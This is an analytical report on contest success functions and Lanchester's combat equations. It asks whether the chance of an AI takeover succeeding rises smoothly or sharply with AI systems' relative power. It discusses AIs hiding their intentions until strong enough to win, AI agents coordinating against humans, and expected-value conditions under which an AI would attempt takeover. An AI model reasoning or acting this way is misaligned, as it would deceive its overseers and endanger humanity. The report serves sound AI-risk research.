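# Contest success functions and whether the probability of AI takeover rises smoothly with relative power

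## What contest success functions are and why their slope matters for AI takeover

A contest success function gives each contestant's probability of winning based on the efforts or forces of all the contestants. Economists use these functions to model lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, elections and wars. They could also model how the chance of artificial intelligence (AI) systems winning a conflict would change as those systems slowly gained power relative to the people and institutions that would resist them. That chance might also rise slowly, or it might stay near zero for a long time and then climb almost to certainty after one small further gain in power.

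A raffle is the simplest case. Two firms want the same government licence, and every dollar a firm spends on lobbying buys it one ticket in a draw. If the first firm spends $100,000 and the second $300,000, the first has a 25% chance of winning. Its chance rises to 50% if it spends $300,000 and to 75% if it spends $900,000. Some experimenters use tickets to explain contests to their subjects this way, according to *That's the ticket*, a review of such experiments.

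If only the rule linking spending to winning changes, so that the licence goes to whichever firm spends more, the first firm has no chance at $100,000 or $299,000 but wins for certain at $301,000. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the loser does not get its money back.

### Where the idea comes from

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that society loses when people compete for privileges, because they spend real resources on influence. Economists call this competition rent-seeking. *The Emergence of the Tullock-Contest* (Buzila, 2018) traces the idea from there to the formal contest Tullock set out in 1975 and 1980, whose simplest version is the raffle above. The mathematics also has roots in a 1958 model of advertising and a 1959 theory of how individuals choose among options (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012, *Contest Functions*).

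Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied these functions well beyond lobbying. He argued that in military combat, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry, each side commits resources and its success depends on how much it commits relative to the others. He let "success" mean either the probability of winning outright or a share of the prize. Probability is the more natural reading for an AI takeover, though a share would fit a conflict that ends in a division of power. In more recent work, Yu (2026), *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives functions that give a contestant some chance of winning before it makes any effort.

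Jia and colleagues compare contest success functions with the production functions that economists use for factories. They note that a factory's inputs yield a definite output, while a contest's inputs yield only probabilities. The inputs to a contest also work against each other, because a contestant's own effort raises its chance of winning and every rival's effort lowers it. They add that the "effort" in the function is often itself the product of other things. In a war, it is military capacity on the battlefield, which a country has to produce from labour, weapons and much else. Similarly, a large stock of computer chips strengthens its owner in a conflict over AI takeover only so far as the owner can turn it into something that affects the outcome.

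### Relative power and decisive strategic advantage

Relative power, or the power ratio, is one side's usable strength divided by the other's. For AI takeover, it is the AI side's strength divided by that of everyone who would resist, including any AI systems that stay on the human side. A ratio of 1 means equal strength, and 0.5 means the AI side is half as strong as its opponents. Defenders can hold the ratio down by strengthening themselves as well as by limiting AI.

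Strength of this kind has no agreed unit. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) combine people, material resources, public support and morale into a single quantity they call force strength. This makes the mathematics tractable, but it assumes that a surplus in one of these can make up for a shortfall in another.

A takeover attempt is an action that one or more AI systems take to disempower humanity, whether or not it succeeds. A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which one or more AIs would succeed at takeover if they tried. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gives the standard wording in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".

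The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith distinguishes four types of this advantage in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). An AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. A set of agents has a coordination advantage if they are able to coordinate and would succeed together. A set has a short-term correlation advantage if humans would lose power if all its agents tried to seize it within a relatively short period, even without coordinating. A long-term correlation advantage is the same, except that the attempts are spread over a longer period, which gives people more time to notice and correct each one.

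These types determine whose power goes into the numerator. In an invented example, four AI agents have a strength of 1 each, and humans and their ordinary tools have a strength of 2. If one agent rebels and the other three help to stop it, relative power is 1 to 5, or 0.2. If all four rebel together, it is 4 to 2, or 2, which is ten times higher even though no agent has become more capable. Carlsmith thinks people can and should prevent any single agent from gaining a unilateral advantage, but he expects that they will probably rely on other AI agents to do it, and that those agents together might then have a coordination advantage.

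The correlation types fit a power ratio less well. Carlsmith concedes that they stretch the notion of a strategic advantage, since the agents share no strategy and might even be fighting one another. Adding up their strengths could then overstate what they would achieve in any one clash and still understate how hard it would be to handle many clashes at once.

### Slopes and steps

The measure of steepness throughout this report is the 10-90 range, which is the factor by which relative power must grow to raise the chance of winning from 10% to 90%. The table applies it to the two rules from the licence example, with the AI side in place of the first firm. The calculation is illustrative, and neither column estimates AI's real chances.

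| Relative power of the AI side | Chance of winning, raffle rule | Chance of winning, stronger side always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% |

Under the raffle rule, the AI side has to go from one ninth of its opponents' strength to nine times their strength, so the 10-90 range is 81. On a graph of the chance of winning against relative power, the curve keeps rising but never quite reaches one. Under the other rule, the graph is flat at zero, jumps vertically to one and stays there. The 10-90 range of this step is 1, because the chance of winning passes 10% and 90% at the same relative power. In practice, people might find it hard to tell a curve with a range of 1.5 from a true step.

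In many of these models, luck makes the curve gradual. Jia and colleagues describe one derivation in which each side's performance is its effort combined with a random shock, and the better performance wins. When the shocks are large, extra effort adds little to a side's chance of winning, and they call the contest noisy. As the shocks get smaller, the stronger side becomes more likely to win, and in the limit it always does.

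The steepness of the curve in relative power does not determine how fast events move in time. If relative power doubled every year, an 81-fold increase would take a little over six years and a 1.5-fold increase about seven months. If it doubled every month, the 81-fold increase would take a little over six months. Gradual progress in AI also does not rule out a decisive advantage at the end of it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues this from historical analogies. Kokotajlo later found an important flaw in one of his key arguments and published an improved version along with an explanation of the flaw.

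### What people can observe before an AI is able to win

If the curve is a step, people can observe AI systems only in conditions where a takeover attempt would fail, until suddenly it would succeed. Good behaviour before the step is weak evidence about behaviour after it, because an AI that wanted power would have had good reason to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the future into these two periods in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that nobody can fully test an AI's alignment (roughly, whether it wants what its makers intended) under the conditions that matter.

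In a footnote to *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith writes that whether an agent can take over the world "isn't a binary", at least from the agent's own point of view, since any attempt has some probability of success. If that probability rises smoothly with relative power, there might be no moment at which some system acquires a decisive strategic advantage, only a series of systems, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried.

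*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a critical response to the book, argues that if AI advances continuously, people will have "more than one chance to get it right", because accidents and harmful uses of AI will come well before a catastrophe. This conclusion also requires the probability of takeover to rise gradually with relative power. If the curve has a step, the AI side's chance of winning will jump there even if its power grows smoothly. Earlier accidents might teach people a good deal about AI in general but still leave them with no experience of an AI that had a serious chance of winning.

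Even then, the argument may not hold. A commenter on *A non-review* grants that an AI might attempt a takeover at 10% odds if it expected more powerful AIs to come along later, and that people might get a warning shot as a result. But the commenter still considers an AI that can take over with 95% confidence a significantly new environment. That seems right, because even if a gradual slope provides intermediate cases, the later ones can still be very different from the earliest.

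A gradual curve also gives a weak AI side some chance of winning. Under the raffle rule, an AI side with a ninth of its opponents' strength has one chance in ten, whereas under a step it has none. This matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith expects many near-term safety cases to rest on the claim that the AI could not do some dangerous thing even if it tried. Under a step, that claim holds until relative power reaches the threshold, but under a gradual curve it is never strictly true, and developers would have to say how small a chance is small enough.

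### The chance of success and the chance of an attempt

All of these curves describe the chance that an attempt succeeds, given that someone makes it. The risk of takeover by this route is that chance multiplied by the chance that an AI makes an attempt. To illustrate with invented numbers, an AI with a 90% chance of winning and a 1% chance of trying poses a risk of 0.9%, while a weaker AI with a 10% chance of winning and a 50% chance of trying poses a risk of 5%.

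Writers on AI risk often focus on either whether an AI would attack or whether it would succeed, and assume an answer to the other question or leave it for later. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues only that AIs could defeat the combined forces of the world, leaving aside whether they would attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) examines when an AI would choose to confront its human overseers, who might otherwise shut it down, and assumes for simplicity that every confrontation succeeds.

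That simplification removes much of what makes the decision hard. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily. If success is nearly certain, it hardly matters how much an AI would mind failing. When its chance is well below 100%, the decision depends on how bad the AI would consider failure, and how much better it would consider a successful takeover than the best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith includes his own earlier work in this criticism. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argued that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans, and he now thinks that report paid too little attention to the trade-offs facing an AI of limited strength. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025)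 identifies the same gap. According to that paper, the most interesting thing to calculate would be how likely an AI is to seek power when its chance is limited and failure is costly, which requires well-founded assumptions about what the AI wants.

Another illustrative calculation shows why the two quantities can behave so differently. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, carrying on peacefully at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. If it goes by expected value alone, it will attempt a takeover only once its chance of success passes 60%. If it values carrying on peacefully at only 5, it will try at anything above 5%. So even if the chance of success rises smoothly with relative power, attempts can begin abruptly, and they can begin while success is still unlikely.

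An AI's decision whether to fight also depends on bargaining. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) notes that most conflicts do not end in war, because war damages both sides. He then applies the standard explanations of why bargaining breaks down, such as poor information about the other side, to AI and humanity. On this view, a high chance of winning might lead an AI to demand better terms instead of fighting.

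### Three positions on the slope

The closest formal models do not establish how the probability of AI takeover changes with relative power. Park and Tegmark use a contest function with an adjustable amount of randomness, but their contestants are two political movements, one seeking to restrict AI and the other to deploy it freely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players racing towards superintelligence, and as technological uncertainty approaches zero, the smallest lead in capability guarantees victory. In both models, the probability of winning can rise gradually or jump suddenly, depending on a number the modeller chooses. Evidence for a particular number has to come from elsewhere, chiefly the theory of combat and the record of real wars.

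One position is that the odds of takeover rise gradually with relative power, because luck and friction mean the weaker side can sometimes win across a wide range of power ratios. Another is that there is a sharp threshold, because a modest advantage compounds during a conflict until the stronger side is almost sure to win. A third is that no single measure of power can describe takeover, because AI systems might gain control through deception, persuasion or the lawful accumulation of wealth, without fighting a contest that a power ratio could summarise.

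## The case that the odds rise gradually: ratio-form and difference-form contests

People who think the odds of takeover will rise gradually expect AI's abilities to improve in small steps, and they expect each step to add only a little to an AI's chance of winning a conflict. Contest success functions bear on how much each step adds, though most written defences of the gradual view concern AI's abilities.

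### Who holds this view

Carlsmith expresses the idea of gradually rising odds most plainly when he mentions a succession of AI systems with ever better chances of taking over. He mentions this only in passing, and otherwise treats the advantage as something an AI either has or lacks.

In his longer report on power-seeking, Carlsmith adds that success depends on both an AI's capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it faces. He expects future societies to be much better than the world of 2021 at detecting and resisting bad behaviour by AI, partly because they will have AI tools. This would slow the growth of the AI's relative power. If the AI side becomes ten times stronger while its opponents become five times stronger, the power ratio only doubles.

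*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that the book takes a very "binary" view of something much more continuous. The essay points out that AI's abilities have grown exponentially but without sudden breaks, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. In the discussion below it, a defender of this position says that treating takeover as a single event hides the different skills an attempt might need, such as hacking and making biological weapons, which models are likely to develop at different stages. Even within hacking, AI might match a top expert of 2025 first, a top team some time later, and the most capable states some time after that.

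Kokotajlo argues against a related view he has often heard, that AI will develop like the Industrial Revolution. Growth would be continuous and spread across many projects and factions that trade with and steal from each other, so no single project or AI would pull far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. This is a prediction about how high relative power will go, and it is compatible with a sharp threshold that no AI reaches.

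None of these arguments establishes how steeply the chance of takeover rises with relative power. That requires an equation linking them, and economists have two main candidates.

### The ratio form

Tullock's contest, of which the raffle is the simplest case, has this general form:

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Here p is the AI side's chance of winning, A is its strength and B is the strength of everyone who resists it. The exponent m, which Hirshleifer calls the "mass effect parameter", is the decisiveness of the contest. The odds of an AI win, p/(1 − p), equal (A/B)^m. They therefore depend only on the power ratio A/B, and doubling that ratio multiplies them by 2^m.

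Across the 10-90 range, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Because the odds are proportional to relative power raised to the power m, relative power must grow by a factor of 81^(1/m). The table gives illustrative calculations for several values of m.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance if the AI side is half as strong | Chance if it is 10% stronger | Chance if it is twice as strong | 10-90 range | Doublings of relative power from 10% to 90% |
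|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 51% | 59% | 6,561 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 33% | 52% | 67% | 81 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 80% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 11% | 57% | 89% | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 72% | 99.9% | 1.55 | 0.6 |
| Infinite | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The last column bears on Carlsmith's succession of systems. If each new generation of AI doubles relative power and m is 1, the chance of a successful takeover takes about six generations to climb from 10% to 90%. If m is 10, a single generation could raise relative power from 0.72 to 1.44 and the chance of success from about 4% to 97%. Carlsmith's remark would still be true, since the chance never goes from exactly zero to exactly one, but no system in the succession would have an intermediate chance of success.

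The choice of m matters most when the AI side is weak. All values of m give a 50% chance at equal strength. But if the AI side has a hundredth of its opponents' strength, its chance is about 1% when m is 1, one in ten thousand when m is 2, and one in a million when m is 3. Two people who agree on how strong today's systems are could therefore differ by a factor of about ten thousand on the chance that an attempt succeeds, if one assumes m is 1 and the other assumes it is 3.

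As m goes to infinity, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's equations of combat give the same result.

Contest functions can also give equally strong sides unequal odds. Jia and colleagues describe versions that weight each side's effort by its effectiveness, and Park and Tegmark add a term that favours either the side defending its own territory or the attacker, depending on its sign. These adjustments matter for AI takeover because defenders who control the power supply might start with a large advantage. Suppose m is 1 and the weights favour the defenders by 9 to 1. An AI side of equal strength then has a 10% chance of winning, and it needs nine times its opponents' strength for an even chance and 81 times for a 90% chance. The defenders' advantage shifts the whole curve to the right, which delays the rise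 in the AI side's odds, but the 10-90 range is still 81, so the rise is no more gradual.

### How luck produces the slope

The ratio form can be derived from a model in which a random shock multiplies each side's effort and the better performance wins. Jia and colleagues credit the first version of this derivation to Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley, who assumed that the shocks follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare.

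If the AI side has a third of its opponents' strength, it wins when its shock is more than three times theirs. For two independent exponential shocks, the chance of this is 1 in 4, the same as under the raffle rule. The same calculation for any pair of strengths gives A / (A + B), so exponential shocks produce a contest with m equal to 1.

Hao Jia, one of the survey's authors, extended the result to other values of m by using a different distribution for the shocks, the inverse exponential. The logarithm of a side's performance is the logarithm of its effort plus the logarithm of its shock, so the weaker side wins if its advantage in log shock exceeds its disadvantage in log effort. With Jia's distribution, the difference in log shocks follows an S-shaped logistic curve whose width is proportional to 1/m, so luck rarely makes up for a large disadvantage when m is high. Jia also showed that,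 with more than two contestants and independent multiplicative shocks, no other distribution yields the ratio form.

This gives a way to judge whether a value of m is believable. In an illustrative calculation from the same formula, luck favours one side or the other by a factor of more than 9^(1/m) in one contest out of five. That factor is 9 when m is 1, about 2 when m is 3, and about 1.25 when m is 10. So anyone who thinks m is 1 for AI takeover must believe that chance events would quite often make one side nine times as effective, relative to the other, as its resources would suggest. That seems possible for a single covert attempt that one alert engineer could expose, but it is harder to believe for a long war between large forces.

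In some contests, the mechanism determines the exponent m. Jia and colleagues describe an innovation tournament in which firms run independent experiments and the firm with the best idea wins a patent. Each experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs 30 of the 100 experiments has a 30% chance of winning, and m is exactly 1. They also describe patent races that match ratio-form contests with m no greater than 1. In these races, the prize goes to whoever makes the discovery first. Part of a conflict with AI might resemble a patent race, for instance if an AI and its opponents were searching for the same software flaw and the first to find it gained control of an important system.

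Luck does not always produce a gradual curve, however. In *Success in contests*, Levine and Mattozzi (2022) study a version of the all-pay auction in which the side with more effort wins with a fixed probability greater than one half. They suggest an election with a chance of corruption as an example. If the fixed probability were 85%, the AI side would have a 15% chance of winning at any strength below its opponents' and an 85% chance at any strength above, so the odds would jump where the two sides are equal. The curve never passes through 10% or 90%, so the 10-90 range cannot describe it. The slope is gradual only if a slightly weaker side wins by luck more often than a much weaker one.

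### Noise that adds, and contests nobody wins

If the shock adds to effort instead of multiplying it, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two sides' strengths. Jia and colleagues list the two best-known cases. Shocks that follow the extreme-value distribution produce the logit function, which is Hirshleifer's difference form. Normally distributed shocks produce the probit function, which economists have used to study competition between employees for promotion. The probit has no simple formula, which is probably why economists use it less. Levine and Mattozzi note that the probit also approaches the all-pay auction as the variance of the shocks shrinks to zero.

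Some contest functions allow for draws. In one that Jia derived, neither side wins if their performances are too close. When m equals 1, the AI side's chance of outright victory is A / (A + cB), where c is greater than 1. If c is 3, two equal sides each win a quarter of the time and draw half the time.

A draw could describe an AI that escapes its developers' control and survives but never comes close to ruling anyone. That outcome would count as a failed takeover, so allowing for draws lowers the AI side's chance of success at every power ratio, but it does not change the steepness. With c equal to 3, the AI side has a 10% chance at a third of its opponents' strength and a 90% chance at 27 times their strength, so the 10-90 range is still 81.

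### Whether the axioms fit a conflict with AI

Another defence of the ratio form starts from properties that a reasonable contest ought to have. In 1996 Stergios Skaperdas, who also co-wrote the survey, showed that only the ratio form satisfies a short list of such properties, or axioms. As Yu restates them, more effort must raise a contestant's chance of winning, and contestants who make the same effort must have the same chance. The relative chances of any two contestants must not depend on what a third one does. And multiplying everyone's effort by the same number must leave their chances unchanged.

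The assumption of equal treatment is clearly doubtful for humans and AI, but dropping it barely weakens the case that the odds rise gradually. Other economists have derived a version that weights each contestant separately, which shifts the curve sideways, as a defensive advantage does.

Independence of third parties is a stronger assumption than it looks. In an invented example with m equal to 2, an AI side has a strength of 2 and two rival states have a strength of 3 each. If all three fight for themselves, the AI side wins 18% of the time. If one state drops out, the AI side's chance rises to 31%, but its odds against the remaining state are still 4 to 9. The axiom requires those odds to stay the same, so it rules out the behavior most people would expect from two threatened states, which is to concentrate on holding back the AI side and leave each other alone.

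If the two states pool their strength instead, the AI side's chance falls to 10%. With m equal to 1, the AI side has a 25% chance whether or not the states pool their strength. Whether a divided humanity is easier to defeat therefore also depends on decisiveness, even leaving aside how the states would coordinate.

Invariance to scale is convenient because the unit of strength does not affect the odds. They are the same whether soldiers or computer chips are counted individually or in thousands. But the axiom also requires the effect of luck to grow in proportion to the forces involved. If both sides had a thousand times more computing power, the outcome would have to be just as unpredictable as before.

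Yu shows that this can easily fail. Suppose three contestants make efforts of 2, 1 and 0, and each also has a headstart worth 1. The strongest has a 50% chance of winning. If all of them double their efforts, its chance rises to 56%, because the headstarts stay the same. An AI might have a headstart if people might hand it control by mistake, however little it did to bring that about. The headstart would matter a great deal while the AI was weak and very little once it was strong.

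Yu also notes that the proofs work for three or more contestants, but that there are counterexamples with only two. With two contestants, there is no third party for the independence axiom to restrict, so the axioms require only that a side's chance of winning rises with the power ratio and that the two sides are treated alike. A curve that rises slowly to 20%, climbs steeply to 80% around equal strength and then flattens out would satisfy this. So if the conflict has two sides, with AI on one and everyone else on the other, the axioms do not rule out a near-threshold.

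### Hirshleifer's difference form

Hirshleifer thought economists had neglected a second family of contests, in which success depends on the gap between the two sides' efforts:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-k(A - B)))

The number k does the job that m does in the ratio form, and a higher k makes the curve steeper.

One of Hirshleifer's reasons was that the ratio form is too harsh on a side that does not fight. A side that commits nothing loses everything if its opponent commits anything at all. Countries sometimes surrender, and Hirshleifer thought this could make sense even against an enemy they could not hope to appease, because finding and extracting all the possible spoils is costly for the victor. Under the difference form with k at 0.04, a side that commits nothing against an opponent's 100 still keeps 1.8%.

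He also wanted the curve to be steepest at equal strength, because he thought an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. In the ratio form with m above 1, the curve is steepest before the sides are equal. This happens at a 25% chance of winning if m is 2, and at 33% if m is 3. If m is 1 or less, every extra unit of effort adds less than the one before.

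Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit a near-ideal battle, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference form to apply where the losing side has refuges, information is imperfect, and the winner gets tired or distracted. A gradual curve seems plausible for AI takeover for similar reasons. Human resistance could survive in places an AI did not control, and the AI would probably not know everything about its opponents.

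The 1.8% could be the share of the prize that a defeated population keeps. If it were the probability of winning outright, an AI with no strength would take over about once in every 55 conflicts, which is implausible. Sanctuaries and incomplete spoils are therefore good reasons to use the difference form when the outcome is a division of power, but weaker reasons to use it to model the chance of total disempowerment.

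### Peace and surrender in the difference form

Hirshleifer showed what his form allows with two numerical examples. In both, each side chooses how much effort to commit, and its profit is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus that effort.

In the example of mutual peace, the prize is worth 100 to each side and k is 0.04. If neither side commits anything, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected profit of 50. The first unit of effort would cost 1 and raise a side's chance by about one percentage point, which is worth about 1. Further units would add less, so neither side has a reason to start, and peace is stable. Peace could not be stable under the ratio form, because even the smallest effort against an opponent making none raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

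In the example of submission, one side values the prize at 400 and the other still values it at 100. The keener side commits about 66 and the other commits nothing. The keener side has a 93.3% chance of winning and a profit of 307.4. The other side has a 6.7% chance and a profit of 6.7, and fighting back would only lower its profit.

Levine and Mattozzi derive a version of the peaceful result without assuming a particular formula. If the contest function is continuous and effort is costly enough, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side wants to change alone) is for both sides to make no effort. So a gradual rise in the odds can affect whether a conflict starts as well as who would win it.

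In Hirshleifer's example, however, peace is possible only if the prize is worth no more than 4/k. With his k of 0.04, that limit is 100, exactly the value he gives the prize. For an AI that valued control of the world far more highly than the effort of seizing it, the prize would be well above the limit. The example also assumes that both sides can choose any level of effort, whereas an AI's options would depend on what its developers had built and how closely they were watching it.

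### The two forms disagree as the sides grow

The two forms can give similar probabilities for conflicts of one size, but they diverge when both sides grow in proportion. The table shows illustrative calculations for an AI side that is always 10% stronger than its opponents.

| Strength of the AI side and its opponents | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 52% | 51% |
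| 110 against 100 | 52% | 60% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 52% | 98% |
| 11,000 against 10,000 | 52% | over 99.9% |

The 10-90 range shrinks in the same way. Against opponents with a strength of 100, the difference form gives the AI side a 10% chance of winning at a strength of about 45 and a 90% chance at about 155, which is 3.4 times as high. Against opponents with a strength of 1,000, the two strengths are about 945 and 1,055, and the second is only 1.12 times the first.

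This happens because the difference form keeps the amount of luck fixed. A shock worth 50 units can easily decide a contest between forces of 100 but hardly matters between forces of 10,000. Under the ratio form, luck grows in proportion to the forces. Real conflicts could well fall between the two. If luck were the sum of many small independent accidents, it would grow roughly with the square root of the forces, so larger conflicts would be more predictable, but predictability would increase more slowly with size than in the table.

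We should expect this kind of growth with AI, since people will use AI to strengthen their defences while AI itself improves. Under the difference form, the curve will therefore get steeper over time even if the AI side's proportional lead stays the same. This is a problem for the gradual view, because Hirshleifer recommended the difference form for conflicts with a lot of friction and imperfect information, and at a large enough scale it becomes nearly a step.

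Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure strength. Jia and colleagues point out that the logit difference form and the ratio form are the same function after a logarithmic transformation. If an AI's usable strength rises by one unit each time its computing power grows by a fixed factor, then a difference form in strength is a ratio form in computing power. We therefore can't say which form applies to AI takeover until we specify what A and B measure.

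### Nothing in the theory sets m or k

The ratio form can produce either a gradual rise or a near-threshold, depending on m. With m at 1 it gives the raffle, and with m at 10 it gives something close to a step. The noise derivation ties m to the size of the shocks, but that size still has to be estimated. The axioms don't fix m either. They also don't single out the ratio form, because *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) gives axioms for contests of Hirshleifer's type. In the difference form, the value of k depends on the units used to measure strength, so a k of 0.04 becomes 40 if strength is counted in thousands instead of single units.

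When economists choose a low m, they often do so for mathematical reasons. Jia and colleagues say that modellers often keep m at or below 1 so that their games have an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise, and that scale invariance is probably popular because it is convenient. Other work derives noisy contests from the aims of an organiser, such as a government that wants lobbyists to make more effort, but an AI takeover would have no organiser to choose the rules. The survey also describes a result by Luis Corchón and Matthias Dahm, who can justify almost any well-behaved contest function for two contestants by choosing suitable preferences for whoever awards the prize. Because their method can justify almost any curve, it is not evidence that the odds rise gradually.

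Modellers of AI conflict have the same freedom. Park and Tegmark use a randomness parameter equal to 1/m, and their simplest model sets it to 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* compares two levels of technological uncertainty, 0.1 and 0.2, in a race between two states. The boundaries between racing and pausing are sharp at the lower level but blur at the higher one, where pausing is in a state's own interest under more conditions. The policy conclusion therefore depends partly on the level of uncertainty the modellers chose.

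The gradual view has some theoretical support. If luck can overcome a small disadvantage more often than a large one, the odds can't rise in an exact step, though they could still rise steeply, for example with a 10-90 range of 1.5. Conflicts that work like a search race should have an m of about 1 or less, but takeover would probably involve more than a search race.

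## The case for a sharp threshold: Lanchester's models of attrition

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for a sharp threshold on the consequences of mistakes. While an AI is too weak to win, its makers can notice that they have failed to align it, correct the problem and try again. If they fail in the same way once it is strong enough to win, nobody will be left to correct the problem. The alignment that people achieve before that point therefore has to hold after it. The argument doesn't require AI to improve in sudden leaps.

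### Before and after

In the comments on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky answers the objection that AI progress is smooth: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." A company could release fifty models, each slightly stronger than the last, and one of them would still be the first that could win.

The online supplement to the book distinguishes AIs by whether they see a realistic way to kill everyone. An AI that people can test safely doesn't see one, because it has none, but a later AI does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. During the trial, the townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

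Researchers might try to get around this by reading the AI's mind, or by building a simulation where it seems to have a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods rely on a theory of how the AI thinks, which nobody can test in the case that matters until the AI has a real opportunity to take over. If the AI creates smarter successors, researchers also need a theory of how minds change from one generation to the next.

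Another participant in the discussion suggests that the probability of an AI takeover succeeding could change gradually. The participant rules out a gradual change in the number of attempts people get at alignment, since it is hard to imagine an AI that kills everyone only if they fail to align it three times in a row. The participant accepts that some AI might begin a takeover with a probability of success well away from zero and one, but expects only a narrow range of abilities to produce such a probability, and the next model might skip that range.

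The width of that range is the slope of the contest function under another name.

### The replies in the 2025 debate

Boaz Barak's *A non-review* extends the story about Bob. There would be many Bobs, he says, with real jobs. One might start as an intern, then manage a team, then run a town and then a province. For the threshold to take people by surprise, all of the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while being imperfect at everything else. Barak thinks people are more likely to see failures of growing size, and that if the story ends badly, it will be because they had many chances and missed them all.

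The change is more abrupt in the book's own scenario, where a company runs its AI on a far larger scale than before and the AI begins to plot. Barak doubts that an alignment technique would work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a 2025 review whose title abbreviates the book's, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also expects a company to scale up more gradually, but he adds that gradual scaling probably wouldn't have saved humanity if the company was as careless as he expects.

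Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it today with current techniques. His main objection is that by the time it arrives, researchers may have worked for years with powerful AIs that sometimes misbehave, and he thinks the book says almost nothing about why this would not help.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related point with a distinction from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post, quotes the passage ("FOOM" is slang for an explosive jump in AI ability). Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky and Soares's defenders answer that earlier work is relevant but insufficient. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds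 It Everyone Dies*, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, especially if people have help from AIs of roughly human ability.

The two sides also disagree about whether the argument depends on a sudden jump in ability. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to a critical review by Clara Collier, says it does not, and points out that the AIs in the book's scenario can't improve themselves much until after humanity has lost power. In a comment on the response, Collier withdraws her most extreme wording but still says the scenario makes sense only if the first AI of general human ability differs radically from earlier systems.

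I think Yudkowsky's side is right that smooth progress doesn't remove the first critical try, and Christiano is right that this leaves open how much people can learn beforehand. A steep contest function would make learning harder, because few or no AIs would have intermediate odds for people to learn from, but lessons from weaker AIs could still be useful. A review on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, says the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The debate offers no equation for the odds of success, but the theory of combat does, and its simplest version produces an exact step in those odds.

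### The square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published his equations of combat in 1916. They describe two forces that shoot at each other until one of them is gone. Let x be the number of units left on the AI side and y the number left on the defenders' side. Each AI unit destroys enemies at a rate a, and each defending unit at a rate b. If every unit can aim at any enemy, then each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

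dx/dt = −b·y

dy/dt = −a·x

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dx/dy = (b·y) / (a·x)

Rearranging gives a·x·dx = b·y·dy. Integrating both sides from the start of the battle, when the numbers were x₀ and y₀, gives

a·x² − b·y² = a·x₀² − b·y₀²

The right-hand side is fixed when the battle begins. If it is positive, the AI side must still have units left when y reaches zero, so it wins. If it is negative, the defenders win. The equations have no term for luck, so the same forces always produce the same result.

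This is called the square law because a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. If 100 AI units face 300 defenders, each AI unit has to be nine times as effective as a defender for the two sides to be equal, since 9 × 100² and 1 × 300² are both 90,000. Three defenders can shoot at each AI unit, so it survives a third as long as it would against one. With nine times the effectiveness, it therefore does only three times as much damage before it is destroyed, which just makes up for the numbers.

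If the AI units are eight times as effective, they all die and 100 defenders survive. If they are ten times as effective, all the defenders die and about 32 AI units survive. The chance of an AI win jumps from zero to one as the multiple passes nine.

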